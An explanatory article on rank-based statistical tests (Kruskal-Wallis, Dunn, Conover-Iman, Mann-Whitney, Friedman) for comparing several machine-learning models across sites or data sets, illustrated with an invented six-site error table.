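# Statistical tests and diagrams for comparing several machine-learning models

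## The score table and the question a test answers

Statistical comparison of prediction models means deciding whether several models, all run on the same data, differ by more than chance would produce. For example, a hydrologist forecasts river flow with three methods at a dozen gauging stations, or a machine-learning team scores eight models on thirty public data sets, and one model has the best average. The average alone does not show whether that model would do best again. Researchers use hypothesis tests to judge this, often ones that work on ranks instead of raw scores. They often add a Taylor diagram, a polar plot that places each model by its correlation with the observations and its standard deviation, or a violin plot, which draws a smoothed and mirrored distribution for each model.

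Nearly all of these tests start from a score table, with one row for each site, data set or other test case, one column for each model, and an error or accuracy score in each cell. A row in which every model has a score is called a block. In the usual machine-learning reference, *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) takes a table of *k* learning algorithms scored on *N* data sets and asks whether the algorithms differ and, if so, which ones. Oh (2026), in *Position*, points out that current benchmarks widely use the same layout, though their rows may be called tasks, subjects, data sets or dimensions. For example, MMLU, which tests language models in 57 subjects, gives a table with 57 rows.

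The table below contains invented data that later sections use again. Three models, A, B and C, forecast a quantity at six sites. Each cell gives one model's root mean square error (RMSE) at one site, which is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and actual values over all forecasts at that site. A lower RMSE is better.

| Site | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
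| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.2 |

Model C has the highest error at every site, always 0.2 above the best model there. The sites differ far more than the models do. Each model's error grows by about 5 between site 1 and site 6, about 25 times the gap between the best and worst models at any one site. The column means (3.52, 3.58 and 3.70) look similar given how widely the errors vary within each column, so C's consistent disadvantage is easy to miss unless the models are compared site by site.

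A and B are harder to separate. A wins at five sites and B at the sixth, and A has the better mean by 0.07, but a small change at one site could reverse the order of the means. If A's error at site 6 were 6.6 instead of 6.1, its mean would rise to 3.60 and be worse than B's, although A would still win at five sites. Oh's complaint about benchmark rankings is that readers assume the model with the best mean also wins on most rows, when the mean only shows that it ranks first on average.

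### What a row stands for

The rows of a score table can be quite different things, and the choice settles what the researcher can learn from it.

| Rows | What changes between rows | Question the comparison bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | The place and its conditions | Will this model win at a new site? |
| Data sets | The whole prediction problem | Will this method win on a new problem? |
| Cross-validation folds | The part of one data set held back for scoring | Will this method win on a new sample from the same source? |
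| Random seeds | The chance elements of training | Will this method win again if someone retrains it on the same data? |
| Single predictions | The case to predict | Will these trained models keep their order on new cases? |

A column headed with a model's name in the score table may stand for a trained model or for the procedure that produced it. Ash, Wognum and colleagues (2025), in *Practically Significant Method Comparison Protocols for Machine Learning*, define a method as a procedure for creating a predictive model from training data, and a model as its output. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, uses two examples to show why the difference matters. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells builds one trained classifier into the device, so it needs the classifier that performs best on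 new cells. A company that sells an e-mail program with a junk filter that keeps learning from each user's mail needs the best learning algorithm, because the program will train a new classifier for every customer.

Dietterich distinguishes nine such questions, according to whether the researcher studies one field of application or several, whether they study fixed classifiers or algorithms, and whether data are plentiful or scarce. The ninth is which algorithm will do better on data from entirely new fields, and he considers it perhaps the most fundamental and difficult. Of the nine, a table with data sets as rows comes closest to addressing this one.

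Rows made of folds come from *k*-fold cross-validation, which produces several scores from one data set. The researcher splits the data into *k* parts, or folds, trains the model on all but one, scores it on the one left out, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. Ten folds is the most common choice in the software-defect studies that *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) covers. With ten folds, each training run uses 90 per cent of the data, so any two runs share most of their training cases and the ten scores are not independent. If the researcher leaves out one whole site at a time, the rows are sites, and the table gives evidence about performance at an unseen site.

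Seed rows deserve more caution than they usually get. A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. In neural network training, it determines things like the initial weights and the order in which the network sees the data. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, varied one source of chance at a time, 200 times each, in five deep-learning tasks ranging from image classification to predicting how peptides bind to immune molecules. Redrawing the data changed the scores most, and changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance. A researcher who trains with twenty seeds on one fixed split therefore sees only part of the variation that a new sample would bring, and may be too confident about new samples.

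Whether a seed makes a proper block depends on what the seed controls. A site is hard or easy for all the models at once, which makes comparison along the row useful. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) warns that the same seed may affect different methods in quite different ways, so two networks run with seed 7 may share no common source of difficulty. For simulation studies, Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises running every method on each simulated network and each seed, then analysing the differences within each pair. There the seed can serve as a block because it redraws the workload that all the methods face.

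### Units of replication

The number of independent rows in a table matters more than the total number of rows. The unit of replication is the thing whose independent repetition supports the conclusion, such as a site, a data set or a training run. Krishnamachari describes a student who simulates a million data packets in one run, with one network layout and one seed, and reports a tiny standard error with *n* equal to a million. The student has only one experimental unit, observed a million times. The remedy is to do, for example, 30 independent runs, reduce each to a single number such as its mean delay, and compute the statistics from those 30 numbers.

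Pseudoreplication means counting dependent observations as if they were independent. The term comes from ecology, where Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, examined 176 experimental studies and found the fault in 27 per cent of them, and in 48 per cent of those that used inferential statistics. The same fault occurs in model evaluation. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, describe a study with 600 short segments of brain recordings from 30 people. For a claim about new people, the study has 30 units, however many segments each person supplied. Their rule is to ask what will be new when the model is used, whether a record, a patient or a hospital, and to count those.

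Treating related questions as independent can make *p*-values much too small. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests language models on industrial maintenance, using about 45 questions generated from each rule. Models tend to get nearly all of a rule's questions right or nearly all wrong. The intraclass correlation averages 0.896, where 0 means that questions from the same rule are no more alike than any others and 1 means that they are interchangeable. The usual correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (45 − 1) × 0.896, or about 40, which leaves an effective sample of roughly 130. For the closest pairs among the leading models, a test that treated each question as independent gave *p*-values about three times smaller than a test that used one score per rule. The test with one score per rule found no significant difference in any of the four closest pairs.

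In the six-site example, the unit is the site if the claim is about new sites. If each RMSE summarised a year of daily forecasts, the table would rest on 2,190 forecasts, but the sample size for that claim would still be six. Demšar likewise uses "sample size" in these tests to mean the number of data sets, however many cases each contains, and says it can be as small as five.

### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

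A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference. For two learning methods, Dietterich's null hypothesis is that if both are trained on the same randomly drawn training set of a fixed size, they will have the same error rate on a randomly drawn new case. Because the random draws are part of the hypothesis, changing what varies from row to row of the score table changes the null hypothesis.

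Suppose we compare two models at ten independent sites, and one of them wins at nine, with no ties. Under the null hypothesis that the models are equally good, each has an even chance of winning at each site, so the probability that one model or the other wins at least nine of the ten is 22/1024, or about 0.021. This is the *p*-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, computed as if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions were true. The test used here is the sign test, one of the simplest for comparing two models over many rows.

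Researchers usually fix a cut-off in advance, most often 0.05, and reject the null hypothesis when the *p*-value is no larger. A Type I error is declaring a difference where none exists. In the ten-site test, rejecting at nine or more wins produces this error in about 2 per cent of studies where the models are equal. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. If one model wins at four sites in five on average, it will reach nine wins out of ten in only 38 per cent of studies, so most studies of this size would miss a fairly large advantage. Failing to reject is therefore weak evidence that two models are equal, especially with few rows.

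*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that misunderstandings of *p*-values are widespread, even among people with advanced statistical training. One of the most common is to treat the *p*-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain that a probability calculated by assuming a hypothesis is true cannot also be the probability of that hypothesis. They add that the 5 per cent error rate describes many uses of a test and does not apply to a single result, because if the null hypothesis is true and a researcher rejects it, the chance that this rejection is a mistake is 100 per cent.

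Another common mistake is to read a small *p*-value as a large difference. With enough rows, even a trivial improvement becomes significant. Greenland and colleagues imagine two drug trials that both find a difference of 3, with standard errors of 2 and 1. Their *p*-values are 0.13 and 0.003. An effect size measures how large a difference is, as distinct from how sure one can be that it exists. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's formal guidance, stress that a *p*-value does not measure effect size.

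Comparing three models in pairs takes three tests, and comparing seven takes 21. Demšar objects to the habit of running all 21 tests and listing the significant ones, since some will pass the cut-off by chance. The customary procedure starts with a single omnibus test, which checks for any difference among all the models. If it rejects the hypothesis of no difference, post-hoc tests compare particular pairs, with an adjustment for the number of comparisons. The two omnibus tests that matter most here are the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the scores in the table together, and the Friedman test, which ranks the models within each block.

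### Why ranks

To rank a row, the researcher gives 1 to the best score, 2 to the next, and so on, and gives tied scores the average of the ranks they would otherwise take. Demšar's example table lists the scores of four versions of a decision-tree program on public data sets. On the iris flower data set, the scores were 0.936, 0.931, 0.916 and 0.931, where higher is better. The ranks are 1, 2.5, 4 and 2.5.

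The main reason for this is that scores from different rows are often not on one scale. An error of 3 may be excellent for a large river and useless for a stream, and averaging the two gives a number with no clear meaning. Demšar accepts that averages can make sense for closely related problems, such as databases on one disease from several hospitals. Ranks also limit the influence of a single odd result. If a misprint turned model C's error at site 6 from 6.2 into 62, C's mean would rise from 3.7 to 13.0, while its rank at that site would stay at 3.

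The paired *t*-test, the standard way to compare two sets of matched scores, needs the differences between them to roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, when the sample is small. Demšar puts the limit at around 30 data sets, and most score tables are smaller than that. Checking for normality first is unreliable because the tests for it have little power in small samples, so they are likely to pass data that are not normal. Rank tests do not require normality.

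The drawback of rank tests is that they discard information. In Demšar's table, the best program leads the runner-up by 0.027 on one data set and by 0.004 on another, but the ranks are 1 and 2 in both cases. When a *t*-test's assumptions hold, the corresponding rank test has less power.

Rank tests are "non-parametric", which means they do not assume that the data follow a particular family of distributions such as the normal. They still make other assumptions. *Statistical tests for homogeneity of variance for clinical trials and recommendations* describes a rank test for equal spread, the Ansari-Bradley test, that assumes the two groups have equal medians. More important for score tables, Greenland and colleagues note that non-parametric methods still depend on random sampling or randomization. In the earlier example of ten sites, the sign test uses only wins and losses. Suppose the sites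 are really five pairs of neighbouring stations with the same weather, so that whichever model wins at one station also wins next door, and one model wins all ten. The sign test, treating the ten sites as independent, gives *p* = 0.002. With only five independent results, the correct figure is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

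## The Kruskal-Wallis test and the pairwise tests that follow it

The Kruskal-Wallis test is an omnibus test for three or more independent groups of scores. Kruskal and Wallis (1952), in *Use of Ranks in One-Criterion Variance Analysis*, presented it as a rank version of one-way analysis of variance, which compares the spread of the group means with the spread of scores within groups. They assumed that all scores are independent, that the scores within a group come from a single population, and that the populations have roughly the same form.

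In a score table, each model's column is a group. Independence means that model A's error at site 1 doesn't help predict model B's error at site 1, which is false whenever a site is hard for every model. The six-site example badly violates this assumption and shows how that affects the test.

### Calculating H

The researcher puts all *N* scores into one list and ranks them from 1 for the lowest to *N* for the highest, ignoring the rows. Tied scores share the average of their ranks, as before. The 18 errors in the example have these ranks:

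| Site | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 5 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| 6 | 17 | 16 | 18 |
| Rank sum | 52 | 56 | 63 |
| Mean rank | 8.67 | 9.33 | 10.50 |

The statistic *H* measures how far apart the mean ranks lie. If there are *k* models, and model *i* has *n*ᵢ scores with rank sum *R*ᵢ, then

H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × Σ (Rᵢ² / nᵢ) − 3(N + 1)

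In the example this is 12 / (18 × 19) × (52² + 56² + 63²) / 6 − 3 × 19, or 0.36. When the models do not differ, *H* roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of *k* − 1 squared, independent standard normal values. With three models, *H* must reach 5.99 for a *p*-value of 0.05. Here *p* = 0.83, so the test gives no evidence that the models differ, although C had the highest error at every site.

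Ties make the ranks less variable, so *H* comes out slightly too small. Dividing *H* by 1 − Σ(*t*³ − *t*) / (*N*³ − *N*), where *t* is the number of scores in each group of ties, corrects this. The correction rarely matters. In Kruskal and Wallis's example of the birth weights of 56 pigs in eight litters, 47 of the weights were tied, and the correction raised *H* only from 18.464 to 18.566.

### Why H has this form

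If the three models' scores all come from the same distribution, every way of dividing the ranks 1 to 18 among the models, six to each, is equally likely. There are 17,153,136 ways to do this, and the exact *p*-value is the share of them that give an *H* at least as large as the observed one. This calculation does not depend on the shape of the distribution of raw scores, so the test does not need to assume normality.

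The ranks 1 to *N* have a mean of (*N* + 1)/2, here 9.5, and a variance of (*N*² − 1)/12, here 26.9. The mean of *n* ranks drawn at random without replacement has the same expected value but a smaller variance, (*N* + 1)(*N* − *n*) / (12*n*). For six ranks out of 18, the variance is 3.17 and the standard deviation is 1.78. In the example, A's mean rank is 0.83 below 9.5, B's is 0.17 below and C's is 1.00 above, so all three are within one standard deviation of the expected value.

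Kruskal and Wallis give a second formula for *H*, equal to the first when there are no ties, that shows this comparison directly:

H = (N − 1)/N × Σ nᵢ (mean rankᵢ − (N + 1)/2)² / ((N² − 1)/12)

Each term is a squared distance from the expected mean rank, scaled by the variance of the ranks. The factor (*N* − 1)/*N* is needed because the models share a fixed set of ranks, so low ranks for one model leave higher ranks for the others. With this factor, *H* averages exactly *k* − 1 over all possible assignments of ranks to models, which matches the mean of the chi-squared distribution that *H* approximately follows. The degrees of freedom are *k* − 1 because the last model's mean rank follows from the others.

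A companion paper, Kruskal's *A Nonparametric test for the Several Sample Problem* (1952), worked out the theory and showed that the test amounts to an ordinary analysis of variance on the ranks. The F ratio, the usual statistic in that analysis, increases with *H*, so both statistics put the possible assignments of ranks to groups in the same order.

For three models, *H* averages 2 when ranks are assigned at random. The example's *H* of 0.36 is well below that, so the models' mean ranks are closer together than random assignment would usually make them.

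### When the approximation needs exact tables

The chi-squared approximation assumes that the mean ranks are roughly normal, which requires a few scores in each group. For three groups, Kruskal and Wallis recommend the approximation when every group has more than five scores, and they print exact probabilities for smaller groups. For more than three groups, they tentatively accept it when every group has at least five scores. The example has six scores per group, which is enough in either case.

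Kruskal and Wallis's bottle-cap example shows how much the choice between the chi-squared approximation and the exact table can matter. Three machines make bottle caps, only one of them runs on any given day, and the data are the output on 12 days, split five, three and four among the machines. *H* is 5.656. The approximation gives *p* = 0.059 and the exact table gives 0.049, so only the exact result is significant at the 0.05 level.

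The exact tables also show that an experiment can be too small to produce a significant result. If a researcher trains three models twice each, the largest possible *H* is 4.571, which happens when the two scores of every model are next to each other in the ranking. Of the 90 ways to divide six ranks among three models with two runs each, 6 give this result, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.067 and no outcome can be significant at 0.05. With three runs each, the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.004.

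### What a rejection shows

The null hypothesis is that all the groups come from identical distributions. A significant *H* therefore shows that the distributions differ in some way, but concluding that the medians differ requires a further assumption. Researchers often overlook this. For example, *Bet v 1 Allergen Is the Main Driver of Disease*, a 2026 paper on pollen allergy in Belgium, describes its use of the test as a comparison of median values.

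The Kruskal-Wallis test can be read as a test of medians if we assume that the distributions have the same shape and spread and differ only by a shift. If model B's distribution of errors is model A's moved up by 0.3, then the median, the mean and every other measure of location also move up by 0.3, so evidence of any difference is evidence of a difference in medians. CRAN's *dunn.test* (2024), the manual of an R package, gives the same condition for reading pairwise rank tests as tests of medians.

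Without that condition, the test responds to what Kruskal and Wallis describe as a tendency for scores in at least one group to be larger, or smaller, than scores paired with them at random from all the groups together. Suppose model P's errors over many training runs are spread evenly between 9 and 11. Half of model Q's errors are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the other half between 10 and 11. Both medians are exactly 10, but in a randomly chosen pair of runs, one from each model, Q has the lower error 61 per cent of the time. With enough runs, the test will reject the null hypothesis.

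Means can also order models differently from ranks, as they nearly do for models A and B in the six-site table. A model whose training sometimes fails can beat a rival in 90 per cent of pairs and still have the worse mean error. Whether the ranks or the means matter more depends on how serious a failed run is, which the test cannot determine.

### Unequal spreads

Kruskal and Wallis conjectured that their test would be fairly insensitive to differences in spread between groups with the same centre, and they checked an extreme case. Two groups of eight scores come from distributions with the same median, but one group varies so much that all its scores fall outside the range of the other. Each of its scores is equally likely to be above or below that range. If seven or more of the eight land on the same side, *H* is at least 6.35 and *p* is about 0.01 or less. This happens in 7 per cent of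 samples, so the error rate is close to what it should be at a 5 per cent cut-off but seven times too high at a 1 per cent cut-off.

The problem grows when the group sizes differ too. *Rank-Based Procedures in Factorial Designs* (2016) simulated the test at a 5 per cent cut-off. When group sizes differed but spreads were equal, the Type I error rate stayed close to 5 per cent for every distribution in the study. When the larger groups also had the larger spreads, the test rejected too rarely, and in another setting with unequal sizes and spreads it rejected too often. The test uses one variance for all the ranks, and the larger groups contribute most of it, so the test overestimates the noise in the comparison when those groups are also the most variable.

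*Statistics decrypted*, a 2021 review of statistical practice, advises against the Kruskal-Wallis test when spreads differ and suggests Welch's analysis of variance, which estimates a separate variance for each group. That is good advice if the researcher wants to compare means. However, Welch's test is more sensitive to outliers than a rank-based test, and five runs per model are too few to estimate each variance well.

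### Unequal group sizes and pseudo-ranks

Unequal group sizes can cause trouble by themselves when the distributions differ. Brunner, Konietschke and colleagues (2018), in *Ranks and Pseudo-Ranks*, show that the same three distributions can give a significant or a non-significant result depending on how many scores the researcher collects from each. Their example uses three unusual dice. Here the faces of each die stand for the errors that one model may have after a training run, all six equally likely:

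| Model | Possible errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 16, 17, 20, 21, 22 |
| 2 | 13, 14, 15, 18, 19, 26 |
| 3 | 10, 11, 12, 23, 24, 25 |

Model 2 beats model 1 in 7 of every 12 random pairs of runs. Model 1 beats model 3 equally often, and model 3 beats model 2 equally often, so none of them is the best. The mean rank of a model estimates its relative effect, which is the probability that a score drawn from the whole pool is lower than a score from that model, with ties counting half. A lower relative effect means a better model. Brunner and colleagues calculate it for three ways of dividing up the runs:

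| Share of runs for models 1, 2 and 3 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2/3, 1/12, 1/4 | 0.486 | 0.465 | 0.549 |
| 1/4, 2/3, 1/12 | 0.549 | 0.486 | 0.465 |

When every model supplies an equal share of the pooled runs, the relative effects are the same, and the test rejects at close to its nominal rate however many runs there are. When the shares are unequal, the relative effects differ, so the test is almost certain to reject if there are enough runs. The shares also affect which model looks best. If model 1 supplies most of the runs, model 2 looks best because it usually beats model 1. If model 2 supplies most of them, model 3 looks best because it usually beats model 2.

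The remedy is to compare each score with the average of the groups, giving every group equal weight whatever its size. An ordinary rank is ½ plus the number of scores in the pool that lie below the given score, with ties counting half (a score ties with itself). A pseudo-rank replaces that count:

pseudo-rank = ½ + (N/k) × Σ (share of group r's scores below the given score, ties counting half)

where the sum runs over the *k* groups. If every group has *n* scores, *N*/*k* equals *n*, and the pseudo-rank is the same as the ordinary rank. For the dice, pseudo-ranks give every model an effect of 0.5 whatever the division of runs.

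Brunner and colleagues find that the problem also occurs with normal distributions of equal spread, in a rank test for two-factor experiments, such as a comparison of two network designs at two training-set sizes. They drew samples from four groups with means of 10, 9, 9 and 8, so the two factors have separate effects and do not interact. With 25 scores in each group, the rank test for an interaction gave *p* = 0.95. With 10, 20, 20 and 50 scores, it gave *p* = 0.0065 using ordinary ranks and 0.78 using pseudo-ranks.

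The paradox can occur only when there are at least three groups and their sizes are unequal. It cannot occur in a full score table, because every column has the same number of scores. It can occur when some training runs crash, or when a team runs its own model fifty times and each rival five times.

### Pairwise tests after a significant H

Three post-hoc tests commonly follow a significant *H*, and they differ in which scores they rank and how they estimate the noise.

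Dunn (1964), in *Multiple Comparisons Using Rank Sums*, keeps the ranks from the pooled list and divides the gap between two mean ranks by its standard deviation under the null hypothesis:

z = (mean rankᵢ − mean rankⱼ) / √[ N(N + 1)/12 × (1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ) ]

If there are ties, the researcher subtracts Σ(*t*³ − *t*) / (12(*N* − 1)) from *N*(*N* + 1)/12. The researcher then compares *z* with a normal distribution, using a stricter cut-off when there are more comparisons. For *p* comparisons and an overall error rate of α, Dunn puts α/(2*p*) in each tail, which is the Bonferroni correction. In the six-site example, A and C differ by 1.83 in mean rank, the standard deviation is √(28.5 × ⅓) = 3.08, and *z* is 0.59. The cut-off for three comparisons at 0.05 is 2.39, so the difference would have to be at least 7.4 to be significant.

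Dunn's own data came from 383 hospital patients in three groups, according to whether someone could care for them at home. The test compared the prestige of their occupations on a seven-point scale, so nearly every score was tied. Comparing patients whose carer could look after them with patients whose carer could not gave a *z* of −1.96, or −2.02 after the tie correction. Dunn counted this as a difference because she had set the overall error rate at 0.20, which gave a cut-off of 1.83. It would not have been significant at 0.05. She argued that researchers making several comparisons should often accept a rate well above 0.05, since otherwise even substantial differences become very hard to establish.

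Conover and Iman (1979), in *On Multiple-Comparisons Procedures*, also keep the pooled ranks, but they estimate the noise from the variation that remains inside the groups:

t = (mean rankᵢ − mean rankⱼ) / √[ N(N + 1)/12 × (N − 1 − H)/(N − k) × (1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ) ]

This formula applies when there are no ties. The researcher compares *t* with a *t* distribution with *N* − *k* degrees of freedom. The extra factor, (*N* − 1 − *H*)/(*N* − *k*), is below 1 whenever *H* exceeds *k* − 1. With 18 scores, three models and *H* = 10, the factor is 0.47, which makes the standard error about a third smaller than in Dunn's test. The test therefore finds more differences than Dunn's.

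Conover and Iman's procedure gives weaker protection against false differences. It runs the pairwise tests only if *H* is significant, and it does not adjust the cut-off for the number of pairs. Conover and Iman concede that the error rate of this second stage "has no real probabilistic meaning". Suppose nine of ten models are equally good and the tenth is much worse. The tenth model makes *H* significant nearly every time. The researcher then tests 36 pairs of equal models at about 5 per cent each, and should expect roughly two false differences. An adjustment such as Holm's, which is less strict than Bonferroni's, removes most of this risk.

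Conover and Iman tested their method in a small simulation of four groups of seven to ten scores, repeated 1,000 times for each condition. With normal data, the method detected 38.0 per cent of the real pairwise differences, compared with 37.9 per cent for ordinary *t*-tests after an analysis of variance. It also declared 3.3 per cent of identical pairs different, compared with 1.6 per cent for the *t*-tests. With data from the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme outliers, it detected 8.7 per cent of the real differences and the *t*-tests detected 1.9 per cent. The simulation did not include Dunn's test, so it does not measure how much the smaller standard error gains over that test.

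The Mann-Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, discards the pooled ranks and ranks only the two models in question. If model *i* has *n* scores with a rank sum of *R* in this shorter list, and its rival has *m* scores, then

U = R − n(n + 1)/2 and z = (U − nm/2) / √( nm(n + m + 1)/12 )

*U* is the number of pairs of scores, one from each model, in which model *i* has the higher score. The example has 36 pairs of an A error and a C error, and C's error is higher in 21 of them, or 58 per cent. Thirty of the pairs compare A at one site with C at a different site. In the six pairs where both errors come from the same site, C's is always higher.

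| Test | Scores that it ranks | Source of the noise estimate | A against C in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn | All 18 | All ranks | *z* = 0.59, *p* = 0.55 |
| Conover-Iman | All 18 | Ranks within the groups | *t* = 0.56, *p* = 0.58 |
| Mann-Whitney | The 12 from A and C | Ranks of these 12 | *z* = 0.48, exact *p* = 0.70 |

These *p*-values have no correction for multiple comparisons. A researcher following Conover and Iman would have stopped at the omnibus test.

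With pooled ranks, unlike re-ranking, the comparison of two models depends on which others are in the study. Dunn considers models whose scores do not overlap. Her formulas show that, with many runs per model, pooled ranks are better at separating two models more than about *k*/2 places apart in the order, and re-ranking is better for closer ones, although she states the reverse in her closing summary. With ten models, re-ranking is therefore better at distinguishing the best from the second best, which is usually the comparison that matters.

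In the dice example, with equal numbers of runs, all three models have the same expected mean rank, so Dunn's test has no difference in mean rank to detect, while Mann-Whitney tests would find all three pairwise differences with enough runs. *Dunn's Test of Multiple Comparisons Using Rank Sums* (2026), the R package's current manual, states the null hypothesis for each pair as an even chance that a random score from one group is larger than one from the other. That describes Dunn's test only when the other groups do not distort the ranks, though it describes the Mann-Whitney test well. For a claim about two particular models, Mann-Whitney tests with a correction for the number of pairs are easier to interpret.

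### Effect size

Eta-squared is the share of the variation in the ranks that lies between the models. Because *H* is a scaled ratio of these two quantities, the calculation is short:

eta-squared = H / (N − 1)

In the example it is 0.36/17, or 0.02, so the model names account for 2 per cent of the variation in the ranks.

Eta-squared is above zero on average even when the models are identical, because *H* then averages *k* − 1. For three models with six scores each, the average is 2/17, or 0.12. The adjusted version, (*H* − *k* + 1)/(*N* − *k*), removes this bias and can be negative. Here it is −0.11, which researchers would normally report as zero. The unadjusted version also cannot reach 1, because scores within a model still have different ranks. For three models with five scores each, complete separation gives *H* = 12.5 and an eta-squared of 0.89.

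Some authors call *H*/(*N* − 1) epsilon-squared and reserve eta-squared for the adjusted version, so a paper should state the formula it uses. Eta-squared describes all the models at once. For two models, *U*/(*nm*) is easier to understand because it is the proportion of pairs, with one score from each model, in which a given model has the higher score.

### Why the test fails on the six-site example

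The total variation in the 18 ranks, measured as the sum of squared distances from their mean of 9.5, is 484.5. Differences between the sites' mean ranks account for 472.5 of this, and the remaining 12 is variation within sites. Differences between the models account for 10.3 of that 12, so a site-by-site comparison attributes most of the within-site variation to the models. The Kruskal-Wallis test ignores the sites, so it counts all 472.5 as noise.

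If A had also won at site 6, so that the order was A, B, C at every site, *H* would still be only 0.42 and *p* would be 0.81. When three models finish in the same order at all *n* sites, and the sites are so different that their scores never overlap, *H* equals 8/(3*n* + 1). *H* therefore falls as sites are added, reaching 0.03 at 100 sites, even though the evidence that the models differ is by then overwhelming.

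Kruskal and Wallis distinguish independent samples from matched ones, such as a comparison of men's and women's weights in which each man is paired with a woman of the same age. They say that *H* is not appropriate for matched data and recommend Friedman's test instead. On the six-site table, Friedman's test gives *p* = 0.006.

The Kruskal-Wallis test doesn't fit this design, but it would suit the same 18 numbers if they came from 18 different sites, with six assigned at random to each model. The three errors near 1.0 would then come from three different sites, and nobody could tell whether A's 1.0 was lower than C's 1.2 because of the model or the site. *H* = 0.36 would be a fair summary, because a difference of 0.2 between models is too small to detect with six sites per model and errors ranging from 1 to 6. Running every model at every site would be a better design.

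In machine learning, the Kruskal-Wallis test most often fits independently seeded training runs. If a researcher trains each of three networks ten times on one fixed data split, with a new seed for every run, the 30 scores form three independent groups. Using ranks loses little power when the data are roughly normal. Kruskal and Wallis cite a result that, in large samples, the two-group version of their test needs only about 5 per cent more data than a *t*-test to have the same power.

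The scores within each column must also be independent. If each model ran at two sites of its own and the researcher entered every daily error as a separate score, this pseudoreplication would make chance differences between the sites look like differences between the models, and the test would reject the null hypothesis far too often. Dependence along the rows, as in the six-site example, instead hides real differences.

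## Rank tests for models scored on the same sites

Blocking means comparing treatments within sets of similar units, so that differences between the sets don't affect the comparison. In a medical trial, a researcher might match patients in groups of three and give each member of a group a different drug. The match is even closer in a score table, because every model runs on the same data at each site. Eisinga, Heskes and colleagues (2017), in *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums*, describe both designs as suitable for the Friedman test, the standard omnibus rank test for blocked scores. In the six-site example, comparing the three errors within each row removes the differences between sites that distorted the Kruskal-Wallis result.

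### The Friedman test

The researcher ranks the models separately at each site, giving 1 to the lowest error:

| Site | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (each) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Rank sum | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| Mean rank | 1.17 | 1.83 | 3.00 |

For *k* models and *N* blocks (in the Kruskal-Wallis formulas, *N* was the number of scores), the statistic is

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [ Σ (mean rankⱼ)² − k(k + 1)²/4 ]

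The part in square brackets equals the sum of the squared distances between the mean ranks and (*k* + 1)/2, the mean rank expected for every model if none were better than the others. In the example, (*k* + 1)/2 is 2, the squared distances add up to 1.72, and the multiplier is 6, so χ² is 10.33. The largest possible χ² is *N*(*k* − 1), here 12, which occurs when the models finish in the same order at every site.

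Under the null hypothesis, all *k*! orders of the models are equally likely at each site. Scores at the same site can depend on each other to any degree, provided that swapping the models' names would leave the probabilities unchanged, but different sites must be independent. With three models and six sites there are 6⁶, or 46,656, equally likely sets of ranks, and 78 of them give a statistic of at least 10.33, so the exact *p*-value is 0.0017. The usual approximation, a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, gives 0.006.

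For small score tables, researchers can look up exact cut-offs. For three models and six blocks, the University of York's *Upper Critical Values for the Friedman Test* lists 7.000 at the 0.05 level and 9.000 at the 0.01 level, and 10.33 exceeds both. With three models and only two blocks, no result can be significant at 0.05, because the two orders match by chance 1 time in 6. With three blocks, the test rejects at that level only if the models rank in the same order in all three.

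The parametric counterpart of the Friedman test is repeated-measures analysis of variance, which splits the variation in raw scores into parts due to the models, the data sets and residual noise. It assumes normal data and sphericity, which roughly means that the differences between any two models vary by the same amount. Demšar considers the sphericity assumption the more serious problem, since nothing about learning algorithms or data sets makes it likely to hold. Friedman compared the two tests on 56 problems in 1940, and they mostly agreed. Four results were significant at the 0.05 level only by the Friedman test, and two only by analysis of variance.

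### The Iman-Davenport F version

Demšar describes the chi-squared version of the test as too conservative, meaning that it rejects less often than its stated level allows. Iman and Davenport (1980), in *Approximations of the Critical Region of the Friedman Statistic*, called the chi-squared approximation "grossly inaccurate" for most commonly used table sizes. They studied alternatives, and the one that Demšar recommends is

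F = (N − 1)χ² / (N(k − 1) − χ²)

which the researcher compares with an F distribution with *k* − 1 and (*k* − 1)(*N* − 1) degrees of freedom. In the example, *F* is 5 × 10.33 / (12 − 10.33), or 31, with 2 and 10 degrees of freedom.

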